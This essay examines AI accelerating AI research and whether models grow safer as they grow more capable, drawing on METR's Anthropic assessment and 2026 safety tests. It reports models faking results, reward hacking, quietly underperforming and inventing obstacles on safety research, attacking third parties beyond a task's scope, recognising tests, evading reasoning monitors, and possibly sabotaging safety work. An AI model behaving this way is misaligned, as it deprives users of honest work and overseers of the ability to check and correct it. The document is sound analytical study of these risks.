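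Records of what researchers produce can be just as ambiguous. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) shows that two different situations could explain the eightfold increase. AI may have made coding at least 23 times as fast, but extra code was worth little, so researchers spent much of the saved time on other work. Or AI may have sped up coding by less, and researchers wrote much more code because it was valuable. Under the first explanation, something other than coding is already holding research back.

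The ceiling in the last column could rise if AI made better use of each experiment. If AI chose experiments well enough for a company to learn twice as much from the same chips, the effect would be the same as doubling its chips, and the ceiling would rise from 2.2 to about 4.4. A shortage of chips would then stop the loop later than the pessimistic model implies. But such gains have a limit, because once a model chose nearly the best experiments available, it could improve little further and would still have to run them. Some questions about large models may also be impossible to test with little compute.

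### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the loop comes from the investigation Christiano cited when he raised his odds of sustained acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes work at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

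METR saw far more than outsiders usually do. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, staff numbers, the amount of code written, spending on AI agents, and surveys of how much each team thought AI was helping. METR also interviewed about 15 staff members. Anthropic withheld some items it considered too sensitive.

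They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

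That confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty because it is calculated using only one way of analysing the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. If the first is right, part of the apparent doubling isn't real. METR's subjective range, from 1.3 to 3, allows for this kind of overestimate.

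Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that users of the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had estimated half that. By the earlier table, a true 12-fold gain in labour with the same chips would make progress 3.9 times as fast in Greenblatt's model and 2.0 times as fast in the pessimistic one. METR's measurement of 1.9 is closer to the pessimistic result, but it does not settle which model is correct, because the figure of 12 comes from informal polls and people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help. If the true gain were only 3- or 4-fold, Greenblatt's model would fit METR's measurement just as well.

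METR was confident that Anthropic's speed-up didn't come from increasing its training compute faster than before. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80 per cent figure is right, the company would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, compared with 1.9 times with it.

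In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power for experiments, separate from the computing power used to train the finished models. Allowing for this extra computing power brings AI's share below 50 per cent. In Greenblatt's model, if labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour produces 55 per cent of the effect (counted in doublings), and 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent is 44 per cent.

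In explaining the past year, it is fair to give AI credit for the extra chips too, since it made them worth using. Counting those chips is less helpful for judging whether the loop could run on its own, because a company can move chips from customers to researchers only until it runs out. Tadepalli's argument also implies that governments could slow the loop by limiting research compute.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration, and found no evidence of a significant one in algorithms, training compute, experiments or data over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it says it isn't confident in its current view. The finding is a reason to doubt confident claims that chips or data are about to run out, but it doesn't show that the pace will double again.

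### What METR couldn't publish

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on that question.

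Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much.

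So the public has to take much of this on trust. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The conclusion is somewhat more credible because it went against the team's expectations. Mowshowitz reports that they hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But the team still disagreed among themselves, and METR thinks its estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too high because Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make an ordinary pace look fast by comparison. It could be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has at times understated the models' real-world effects.

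In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If she is right, the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research became strong enough to count as a warning some time before anyone outside the company could have known.

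### How far AI is from doing research alone

People were in charge throughout this acceleration. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". The formula for $r$ assumes that AI does the research without people, but people can still limit its speed even after AI does most of the work. If people still do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, and every project needs that tenth, research can't become more than ten times as fast even if AI does the rest instantly.

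Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects AI to eventually start improving itself without people but doubts that progress would then run away. From the data available in September, he estimated that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, which puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining. In a simple model with a strength of 0.2, each gain in AI leads, through better research, to another gain a fifth as large, and the total comes to 1.25 times the original gain. At a strength of 1, the gains would never shrink.

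Naam's case rests partly on how often AI fails at small pieces of research. Inside OpenAI, models working without help finished tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes only 86 per cent of the time. A project that needs ten such tasks in a row would succeed 22 per cent of the time if the failures are independent and nobody repairs them. He also cites a chart from Anthropic in which AI helps with or leads more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completes none entirely by itself.

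His estimate and METR's finding conflict less than they seem to, because AI could double the pace of research once, as a very good tool does, without making each later improvement easier than the one before. But Naam had also argued that AI progress showed no sign yet of speeding up, and METR's assessment two months later weakens that part of his case. High failure rates are also a fragile reason for confidence, because the success rate on long projects can rise very quickly once each step becomes a little more reliable.

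The research that AI finishes also has to be correct. In some of the incidents that METR described in May, agents had faked their results. A company that relied on such results would build its next model partly on false findings, so it would need people or other models to check the agents' work, which would slow the loop down. Faked results could also hide a safety problem, which would make the loop harder to supervise.

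Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, expects AI to become good at AI research abruptly. He argues that this research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI recently went from useless to superb, because both reward enormous persistence in pursuing easy gains. The comparison works best for research that a computer can score quickly, such as making a training program run faster, and less well when a result appears only after a large training run or when the hard part is deciding what to measure.

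### Forecasts, and what would set the pace

The AI Futures Project, whose 18-month takeoff Gan used to study how speed affects risk, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. According to Naam, the project says it still expects roughly this future, and that events are following the scenario more closely than it had thought they would. Mowshowitz says METR's twofold speed-up is several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. In Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027, and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

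Naam thinks the scenario in *AI 2027* is well ahead of reality. In it, AI succeeds at 11-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time by July 2026, while OpenAI's figure for its own research that month was about 15 minutes. How much AI can do unsupervised probably matters more to the feedback loop in AI research than its benchmark scores do. The scenario also depends on the trend continuing through the last and possibly hardest part of automation, in which people stop checking the work.

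Worry about the loop extends well beyond forecasters. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have joined Anthropic's Jack Clark, OpenAI's Pachocki and others in a paper warning of an intelligence explosion. Nobody has a good measurement of $r$, and their agreement doesn't provide one. But the warning from Clark and Pachocki is still some evidence, because their companies have private data that outsiders can't see and commercial reasons to play down a danger in their own research.

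Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, is agnostic about whether AI progress will become explosive and doubts that it matters much in practice. In his introduction to Naam's essay, he predicts that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not progress explodes in 2027. If he is right, people need to prepare either way, and an explosion would leave them fewer years to do it. Having more years would help a lot if safety research works, but very little otherwise.

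Even if the loop runs fast, its effects on most of the world could come slowly, because hospitals, courts and factories may take years to change how they work. This delay gives less protection at AI companies, which need nobody else's permission to use a new model in their own research and whose staff are keener to adopt one than almost anyone. A thousand agents could be rewriting a company's training code while few other organisations had started using the model. AI companies can still choose to slow down, as Anthropic did when it postponed its training run, but their competitors might not do the same.

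## Whether models become safer as they become more capable

A company that hands its research to AI needs that AI to behave well. Many researchers have become less worried about this because newer, more capable models have generally behaved better than older ones. If that trend lasts, faster progress would also bring better behaviour sooner. But if the trend reverses at some level of capability, the earlier good record could make people careless just as models become more dangerous.

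### The good news up to early 2026

In March 2026 Barak wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that models had become more aligned as they became more capable on several measures, including how well they followed their developers' written specifications. He thought alignment might have stalled once models did more than people could reliably check, and he was especially encouraged that it had kept improving even though models had arguably passed that point. He had also seen no very significant scheming or collusion among models, so developers could use some models to monitor others.

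In late 2025, Garriga-Alonso, who also expects capability to keep rising smoothly, had made the stronger claim that as developers trained their models harder, the models got better at doing what developers intended. Older theories of misalignment had predicted that training a model harder on an imperfect reward would instead give it aims people don't share.

Garriga-Alonso also reinterprets some well-known cases of AI dishonesty. In one experiment, an AI stock trader under pressure from its managers got an insider tip, traded on it and covered it up. He thinks the model guessed that its managers wanted this. The model almost never behaved this way when its instructions strongly discouraged it, and did so almost every time when they strongly encouraged it. He had also seen less *reward hacking* (getting a reward by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task) than he expected,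 and thought each release reduced it further.

Readers of Garriga-Alonso's argument offered counterexamples. One pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tasks 35 per cent of the time, even when the prompt asked it to say if a task was impossible. Another had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document, and it had made them up. Garriga-Alonso himself said the evidence was evenly balanced on resistance to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Larger models weren't consistently harder to trick unless developers had trained them specifically to resist.

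In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. According to Transformer, he found current models more aligned than he had expected, and he is optimistic about using weaker, trusted models to oversee stronger ones.

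Good behaviour alone could hardly justify lowering the estimated chance of extinction from 45 to 6.5 per cent, which divides the odds by about twelve. By Bayes' rule, the evidence would have to be about twelve times as likely if AI is going to turn out safe as if it is going to cause extinction. But in some of the futures that end in extinction, models behave well until they are much more capable, so the evidence today would look the same. If this happens in half of those futures, good behaviour now is at most twice as likely in the safe futures, and an estimate of 45 per cent should fall no lower than about 29. Reaching 6.5 per cent on this evidence alone would require believing that such a late reversal happens in at most about one in twelve of the futures that end in extinction. Dalrymple also drew on his hopes for AI oversight, so this may be unfair to him. Still, anyone who is reassured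 by today's models is relying on some view about how likely a late reversal is.

### Behaviour that got worse in 2026

GPT-5.6 Sol went against this trend that summer. Before releasing it, OpenAI tested it on coding tasks taken from its employees' real work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about 1 in 400 tasks, Sol did something a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results. It did this far more often than GPT-5.5. METR found that Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested. Sol's 50 per cent time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

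The next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, seemed to correct much of this. The Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI to build a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra also set off about half as many serious misalignment warnings as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

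But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite trend when it tested whether models would attack third parties outside the scope of a task. Some runs ended in a simulated *supply-chain attack*, which means tampering with software the target relies on. OpenAI also found that Astra did worse work when a task looked like safety research.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
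| Went beyond the authorised target (OpenAI) | – | 48% | 0% |
| Completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (AISI) | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Shortfall on tasks framed as safety research (OpenAI) | – | about 0 | 6 points |

AISI's result is a reversal, with some qualifications. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and that Astra may have realised it was in a simulation. AISI gave GPT-5.5 a smaller set of tests. Weaker models may also have failed to complete attacks partly because they lacked the skill. Astra attacked much less often when AISI told it that anything not listed was out of scope, but it didn't stop entirely. In some runs it wrote that an action was out of scope and then took that action anyway.

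The first two rows may differ because OpenAI based its test on a failure it already knew about and had every reason to fix, while AISI was looking for a somewhat different one. A model can improve on the failures its developers are working on and get worse on others.

### Worse work on safety research

The last row of the table matters most to anyone who hopes AI will help align its successors. OpenAI's researchers first noticed the problem in August 2026, when Astra kept inventing obstacles and abandoning solutions that worked. One researcher who was using Astra to evaluate sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then progressed rapidly after switching to another model.

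IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes an OpenAI investigation that used two versions of each coding task. The versions differed only in names, comments and documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like capabilities research. OpenAI graded the work against a hidden list of items. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items in the safety version and 16 per cent in the capabilities version, while Sol did about equally well on both.

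Open refusals explain little of the gap. When OpenAI left out the runs in which Astra refused, the gap narrowed from 6 points to 5. Leaving out runs in which Astra's chain of thought included a decision to withhold help reduced it to 4.7 points. The gap nearly disappeared, at 0.75 points, only when OpenAI left out every run with even a passing ethical doubt.

OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation for GPT-6 Astra's underperformance on safety research tasks is too much caution. Safety researchers often do things that look dangerous, such as training a model to evade monitors. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, reports that telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50 per cent larger. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, but couldn't rule out motives that Astra hadn't written down. The researcher Neel Nanda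 objected that an aligned model would just tell the user it didn't want to help. Nate Soares took the surprise as a sign that developers have no idea what is going on inside their models and should back off.

This is a real reversal, since a more capable model developed a fault that its predecessor didn't have. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the fault, which may be a side effect of safety training. If so, two meanings of "more aligned" can conflict, because teaching a model to avoid work that looks dangerous can make it worse at research meant to prevent danger. The known problem was small in employees' everyday use. Astra's chain of thought contained a decision to withhold help without saying so in 0.25 per cent of safety requests and 0.11 per cent of capabilities requests, though the true rates may be higher.

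Evan Hubinger, who leads the team that stress-tests alignment at Anthropic, had worried about a more dangerous version of this. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he called current models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about later ones. In an exchange with Garriga-Alonso, he said his main fear was that a misaligned model would sabotage safety research. Such a model could pass its aims on to its successor and leave the takeover to a later, more capable model, so it wouldn't need to be able to take over the world itself. As far as anyone can tell, Astra wasn't doing this. But to detect such sabotage, a developer would also have to notice research going slightly worse than it should, which took OpenAI's staff some time even when the cause was apparently innocent.

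### Cheating rates at the end of 2026

The latest figures on reward hacking are more encouraging, at least for some companies. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the figures for the Anthropic models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash in this selection:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
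|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The best of these results support Garriga-Alonso's view that developers can train reward hacking away, but they don't show that greater capability alone gets rid of it. The highest rate is almost eighty times the lowest, which suggests that low rates depend heavily on how a company trains its models. A company that put less effort into preventing reward hacking could presumably build a very capable model that cheats a lot.

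Measured rates of cheating also depend on the test. In October, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11 per cent of the time, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 per cent. Grok cheated 78 per cent of the time. On a third benchmark, still in development, Opus 5.5 cheated about 30 per cent of the time. Its rate was therefore 4, 11 or about 30 per cent depending on the benchmark, so a user can't tell from one benchmark how often the model will cheat at work.

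### Tests that models recognise

A falling rate on any test is weaker evidence if models can tell they are being tested. In November 2026 METR reported that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests. Its researchers had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. The agents often noticed that an environment looked fake or that a task was a *honeypot*, a chance to misbehave that testers had planted as a temptation. This makes the alignment trend harder to measure, but it doesn't show that the trend has reversed, because models that recognise tests may still behave well outside them.

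peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gives an idea of how large the effect could be. In one honeypot, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34 per cent of the time. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated 7 per cent of the time. The same line had hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

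If other tests work the same way, a model could appear to behave better just because it has got better at recognising tests. For example, a model might cheat 34 per cent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and 7 per cent when it does. If it went from recognising no tests to recognising all of them, its measured cheating would fall by four fifths, even if its behaviour in ordinary work stayed the same.

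But recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, models that often reasoned about how they would be graded respected warnings more in real use than in similar tests. The company thinks this depends partly on what a model believes the test is for. A model might think the tester wants to see whether it can get past an obstacle. Models that did better on the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for ranking them.

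Rankings help a company choose between two models, but they don't show whether either is safe enough. Apollo Research had early access to GPT-6 Astra and, as Transformer reports, concluded that the model's awareness of being tested made the results somewhat useless. Redwood Research argues that developers overstate how reliable their alignment assessments are. It adds that auditors in one recent exercise failed to identify a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

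### Fewer failures, more harm

Even a perfect measurement of how often models fail wouldn't show how much danger they pose. Expected harm also depends on how many tasks they do and how much damage each failure causes:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{tasks} \times \text{failure rate} \times \text{harm per failure}$$

If the failure rate drops from 10 to 2 per cent while the harm of each failure rises tenfold, expected harm doubles. If both trends continue, it keeps doubling:

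| Failure rate | Harm per failure | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2% | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.4% | 100 | 0.4 |
| 0.08% | 1,000 | 0.8 |

A chart of the first column would look like a great success. The numbers are invented, but Barak describes the same problem when he says that alignment is improving too slowly to match the rising stakes. The problem also grows as models are used more. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat each day.

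Expected harm can also fall, if failures become rarer faster than they become more harmful. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 to avoid covert actions such as lying and sabotage, and the rate of these actions across 26 tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. If the reduction were as large in real use, expected harm would fall by more than two thirds even if each failure did ten times as much harm. People also have some control over how much harm a failure can do, since they decide which passwords an agent gets and whether it can act without approval.

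Averages are less useful for irreversible failures. If each task has a one-in-a-million chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one in a million independent tasks is 63 per cent. This is roughly why the AI researcher Stuart Russell says companies would need to make their systems millions of times safer to reach the levels of risk people accept from nuclear reactors. By comparison, an improvement from 4 per cent to 0.8 per cent is fivefold.

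### Why good behaviour might not carry over

So far the harm has grown because models do more, while their behaviour has mostly improved. A sudden reversal of that improvement would be worse. In 2022, Soares gave the best-known argument for expecting such a reversal, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He argues that abilities generalise further than good behaviour does. A model that learns to plan well in one field can use much the same skill in others, and failures will expose its mistakes. For example, a rocket designed with bad physics doesn't fly. Nothing similar corrects a model's aims, because a model with slightly wrong aims can still succeed at everything it tries. When its abilities start to work across many new fields at once, it may therefore behave well only in situations that resemble its training.

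Some evidence suggests that aims generalise better than this. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code. The model became immoral in general, for example advising a bored user to try expired medicines. Even Yudkowsky thought this might be good news, because a handful of good habits might spread as widely as the one bad habit did.

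A later experiment at Anthropic suggests the opposite. Researchers trained a version of Claude, called "Hacker Opus", on the worst training tasks they could find, which encouraged cheating. It cheated freely on graded work but behaved no worse than ordinary Claude elsewhere. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see. If bad behaviour can stay confined to one kind of situation, good behaviour probably can too, and Soares's argument depends on this.

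Garriga-Alonso asks why models would suddenly start thinking about taking over when they never have so far, even though the idea is all over their training data. He accepts that they aren't yet capable enough to succeed, but argues that they also aren't capable enough to hide such thoughts in their chain of thought, so people would have noticed any scheming.

Hubinger's answer concerns future training, so it doesn't require models to be secretly scheming today. He thinks this training will put much stronger pressure on models to pursue long-term goals, in settings where gaining power and resources directly raises their reward. A model with aims of its own would then have a reason to act as if it were aligned. If it did, training that judged only results would stop correcting those aims, because the results would look fine. Garriga-Alonso replies that most conceivable agents might behave like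 this, but developers start with models that have absorbed human ideas of right and wrong, and they can also monitor a model's reasoning and internal activity. Hubinger finds that plausible enough to put less than 50 per cent on each of his scenarios ending in catastrophe. Garriga-Alonso's question is a good reason to doubt that scheming is common in the models he was describing, but it doesn't show what much stronger training would do.

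### When people can no longer check the work

Leike's answer, that researchers are still working on easy mode, is more about people's ability to oversee models than about the models themselves. As long as people can judge a model's work, they can see when it misbehaves and correct it. They might lose that ability once AI passes Amodei's threshold and becomes more powerful than people, even if the model's aims stayed the same. Greenblatt also told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

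However, AI doesn't surpass people at everything at once, so the change may be less abrupt than the word "threshold" suggests. Models can already produce proofs that the best mathematicians couldn't find, and a computer can check a proof, so people don't have to trust whoever wrote it. But no program can check whether a plan for aligning the next model will work. The danger would come when models surpass people at work that no program can check.

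Garriga-Alonso proposes that each generation of models help supervise the next. He cites an experiment in which people with little expertise managed to supervise a stronger model with help from AI. Hubinger agrees that this is the main hope and thinks it has a reasonable chance of working. But he says Anthropic still relies extensively on people to catch alignment problems, so nobody has yet shown that the plan works without them.

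### Training that rewards appearances

Reinforcement learning could also make a model behave badly, because the reward depends on what the grader can detect. Suppose an agent earns a reward for passing a check and nothing if it is caught cheating. If it can do a task honestly 60 per cent of the time, cheating earns more on average only if it escapes notice more than 60 per cent of the time. A model that gradually gets better at fooling the grader could therefore switch quite abruptly from honest work to cheating. On an impossible task, honest work earns nothing, so cheating earns more on average if it has any chance of escaping notice. This is one reason researchers blame impossible training tasks for some of the bad behaviour in 2026.

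Astra's covert underperformance may be an example. The gap between safety and capabilities work was almost zero early in its reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points as training continued. One of the automatic graders gave a higher score for quietly withholding help than for openly refusing or completing the whole task, but OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader was the cause.

Developers can reply that they can repair bad tasks and graders once they find them, and the low cheating rates of the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models suggest that this works. But *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, where Soares works, reports that cheating this year has looked more deliberate and involved more steps. Both could be true if developers are removing the simple kinds of cheating first. While checking Fable 5.2, which looked unusually honest, peralice at first thought the graders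 were wrong to mark some runs as cheating. On closer inspection, the model had lied about its solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its code by just enough to misrepresent what the solutions did.

### Losing sight of the reasoning

Garriga-Alonso assumed in his question that people would see scheming in a model's chain of thought. That was fairly reasonable at the time, because METR had found in August 2025 that Claude, GPT and Gemini all struggled to evade monitors. The 2026 models are much better at controlling what they write. When OpenAI told its models to alter their reasoning in particular ways, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent on reasoning of roughly a thousand tokens. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning at all. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's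 finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

A loss of readable reasoning could let a reversal go unnoticed, even though it doesn't make a model's aims any worse. It also makes the absence of visible scheming in a new model weaker evidence than it was in 2025. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Transformer that monitoring the chain of thought has "no good substitute now".

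OpenAI replies that these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI has also seen no sign of models hiding messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, so the danger may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A model would probably still have to write out its reasoning to carry out a complicated plot. This offers some protection against an elaborate takeover attempt, but less against sabotaged research, because flipping the sign of one result takes hardly any thought. The protection would disappear if today's models were replaced by a new kind that reasons in a form people can't read.

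## What longer timelines would do to these trends

That kind of replacement becomes more likely the longer powerful AI takes to arrive. Language models have improved so quickly that if they can lead all the way to AI far beyond human ability, they will probably do so within years. If nobody has built such a system by 2050, something must have got in the way. Companies may have run short of chips, electricity or investors, or developers may have slowed down, either by agreement or because governments made them. Or perhaps language models never learned to do something essential, and people had to find a different kind of AI.

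Any of these would slow capability growth, but they would affect safety differently. After a chip shortage or an agreed slowdown, the AI of 2050 could still be developed, through many generations, from today's models, and researchers would have spent decades improving safety methods that still apply to it. If language models turned out to be a dead end, much of the evidence that models are getting safer would concern a technology no longer in use.

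A long wait for powerful AI would also be evidence that language models weren't good enough to produce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance they are good enough. The chance that powerful AI takes more than twenty years is 10 per cent if they are, because people might hold it back, and 70 per cent if they aren't. After twenty years without powerful AI, the probability that language models weren't good enough rises from 20 to 64 per cent. So people who expect powerful AI to take decades shouldn't simply assume that today's trends will continue that long.

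### More years to work on the same kind of AI

If the technology stays much the same, extra time mostly helps, apart from the risk that people gradually come to depend on AI. A developer that releases a model every four months gets nine chances to notice and fix its mistakes in three years, and sixty chances in twenty years. Governments would also have time to pass laws and work out how to verify an international agreement.

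One alignment researcher has tried to work out how much time safety research needs by counting person-years. The comparison uses a scale of difficulty drawn up by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which runs from trivial to impossible and has three well-known problems in between:

| Problem | Person-years of work |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe, 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo moon landings, without the Soviet programme | about 3.5 million |
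| P versus NP, a famous question about whether answers that are easy to check are also easy to find | 3,000 to 6,000 by early 2026 |
| AI safety, 2001 to early 2026 | 3,600 to 27,000 |

The middle of the last range is about 10,000. Engineers had done that much work on steam engines by the 1880s, when the engines were nearly safe. Rocketry reached the same total around 1950, almost twenty years before the moon landing. The researcher thinks alignment is probably harder than steam-engine safety and easier than Apollo, and guesses that about 10 per cent of the work is done, or 20 per cent leaving aside the laborious detail. Alignment could instead be like P versus NP, where people need a new idea and adding more staff hardly helps.

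The percentages are a gut feeling, as the researcher admits, and the counts are shaky too. Language models produced most of them, and different models gave ranges for AI safety that barely overlapped. Still, they allow a rough calculation. The field has been growing by about 20 per cent a year, which makes all the work so far equal to about five and a half years at the present level of effort. The rest would then take this long:

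| Growth of the field per year | If 10% of the work is done | If 20% is done |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 years | 22 years |
| 20% | 13 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 8 years | 6 years |

Safety work is unfinished in every case if powerful AI arrives in five years, but twenty years is enough to finish it if the field keeps growing. That growth might stop if language models stalled, because people have become interested in AI safety largely as AI has advanced. Applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose from 460 for summer 2023 to more than 1,220 a year later, and many of those people could leave for other fields if a stall lasted long enough.

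The estimate also assumes that superintelligent AI will be a language model or something much like one. The researcher is optimistic partly because of what language models already do well, such as answering subtle questions about what people value, which means nobody has to write human values out by hand. A different kind of AI could undo some of that progress. If a new method made half of the field's work useless just after it was finished, the field, still growing at 20 per cent a year, would need another 2.2 years to replace what it had lost. That delay would be manageable only if the new method took longer than 2.2 years to become dangerous.

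### Successors whose reasoning people can't read

One reader of Garriga-Alonso's case for optimism had become more pessimistic over the previous year, largely because they had come to expect longer timelines. The reader thinks growth in computing power will slow sharply around 2030 and that something else will eventually overtake language models. The most likely successors would be *recurrent* networks, which feed their own internal state back into themselves.

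Today's language models can do only a limited amount of thinking before each word, so they need a written chain of thought for long problems. A recurrent network could carry a long line of thought forward as lists of numbers, leaving no written reasoning to monitor.

A successor might also keep learning while people use it. Today's models mostly stop changing when their training ends, so they keep much of what they absorbed from human writing. If a system kept learning for years, its humanlike starting point would matter less and less, and a safety test would show only how the system behaved on the day of the test.

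This is a serious problem for Garriga-Alonso, because readable reasoning and humanlike pretraining are two of his main reasons for optimism. He replied that recurrent networks aren't necessarily harder to interpret. He has studied their internal workings and finds them easier to study than those of language models, though he says he is biased because he is one of the few people in the field who promote this work. He granted that other things might get worse, since reinforcement learning would be much easier and cheaper with such networks.

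The reader agreed that interpretation might get easier, but pointed out that many near-term safety plans depend on the chain of thought. Developers would give up a method they already use and have to build a replacement for an unfamiliar kind of network. They might succeed, especially if the change was gradual, but today's good record wouldn't be evidence that they had.

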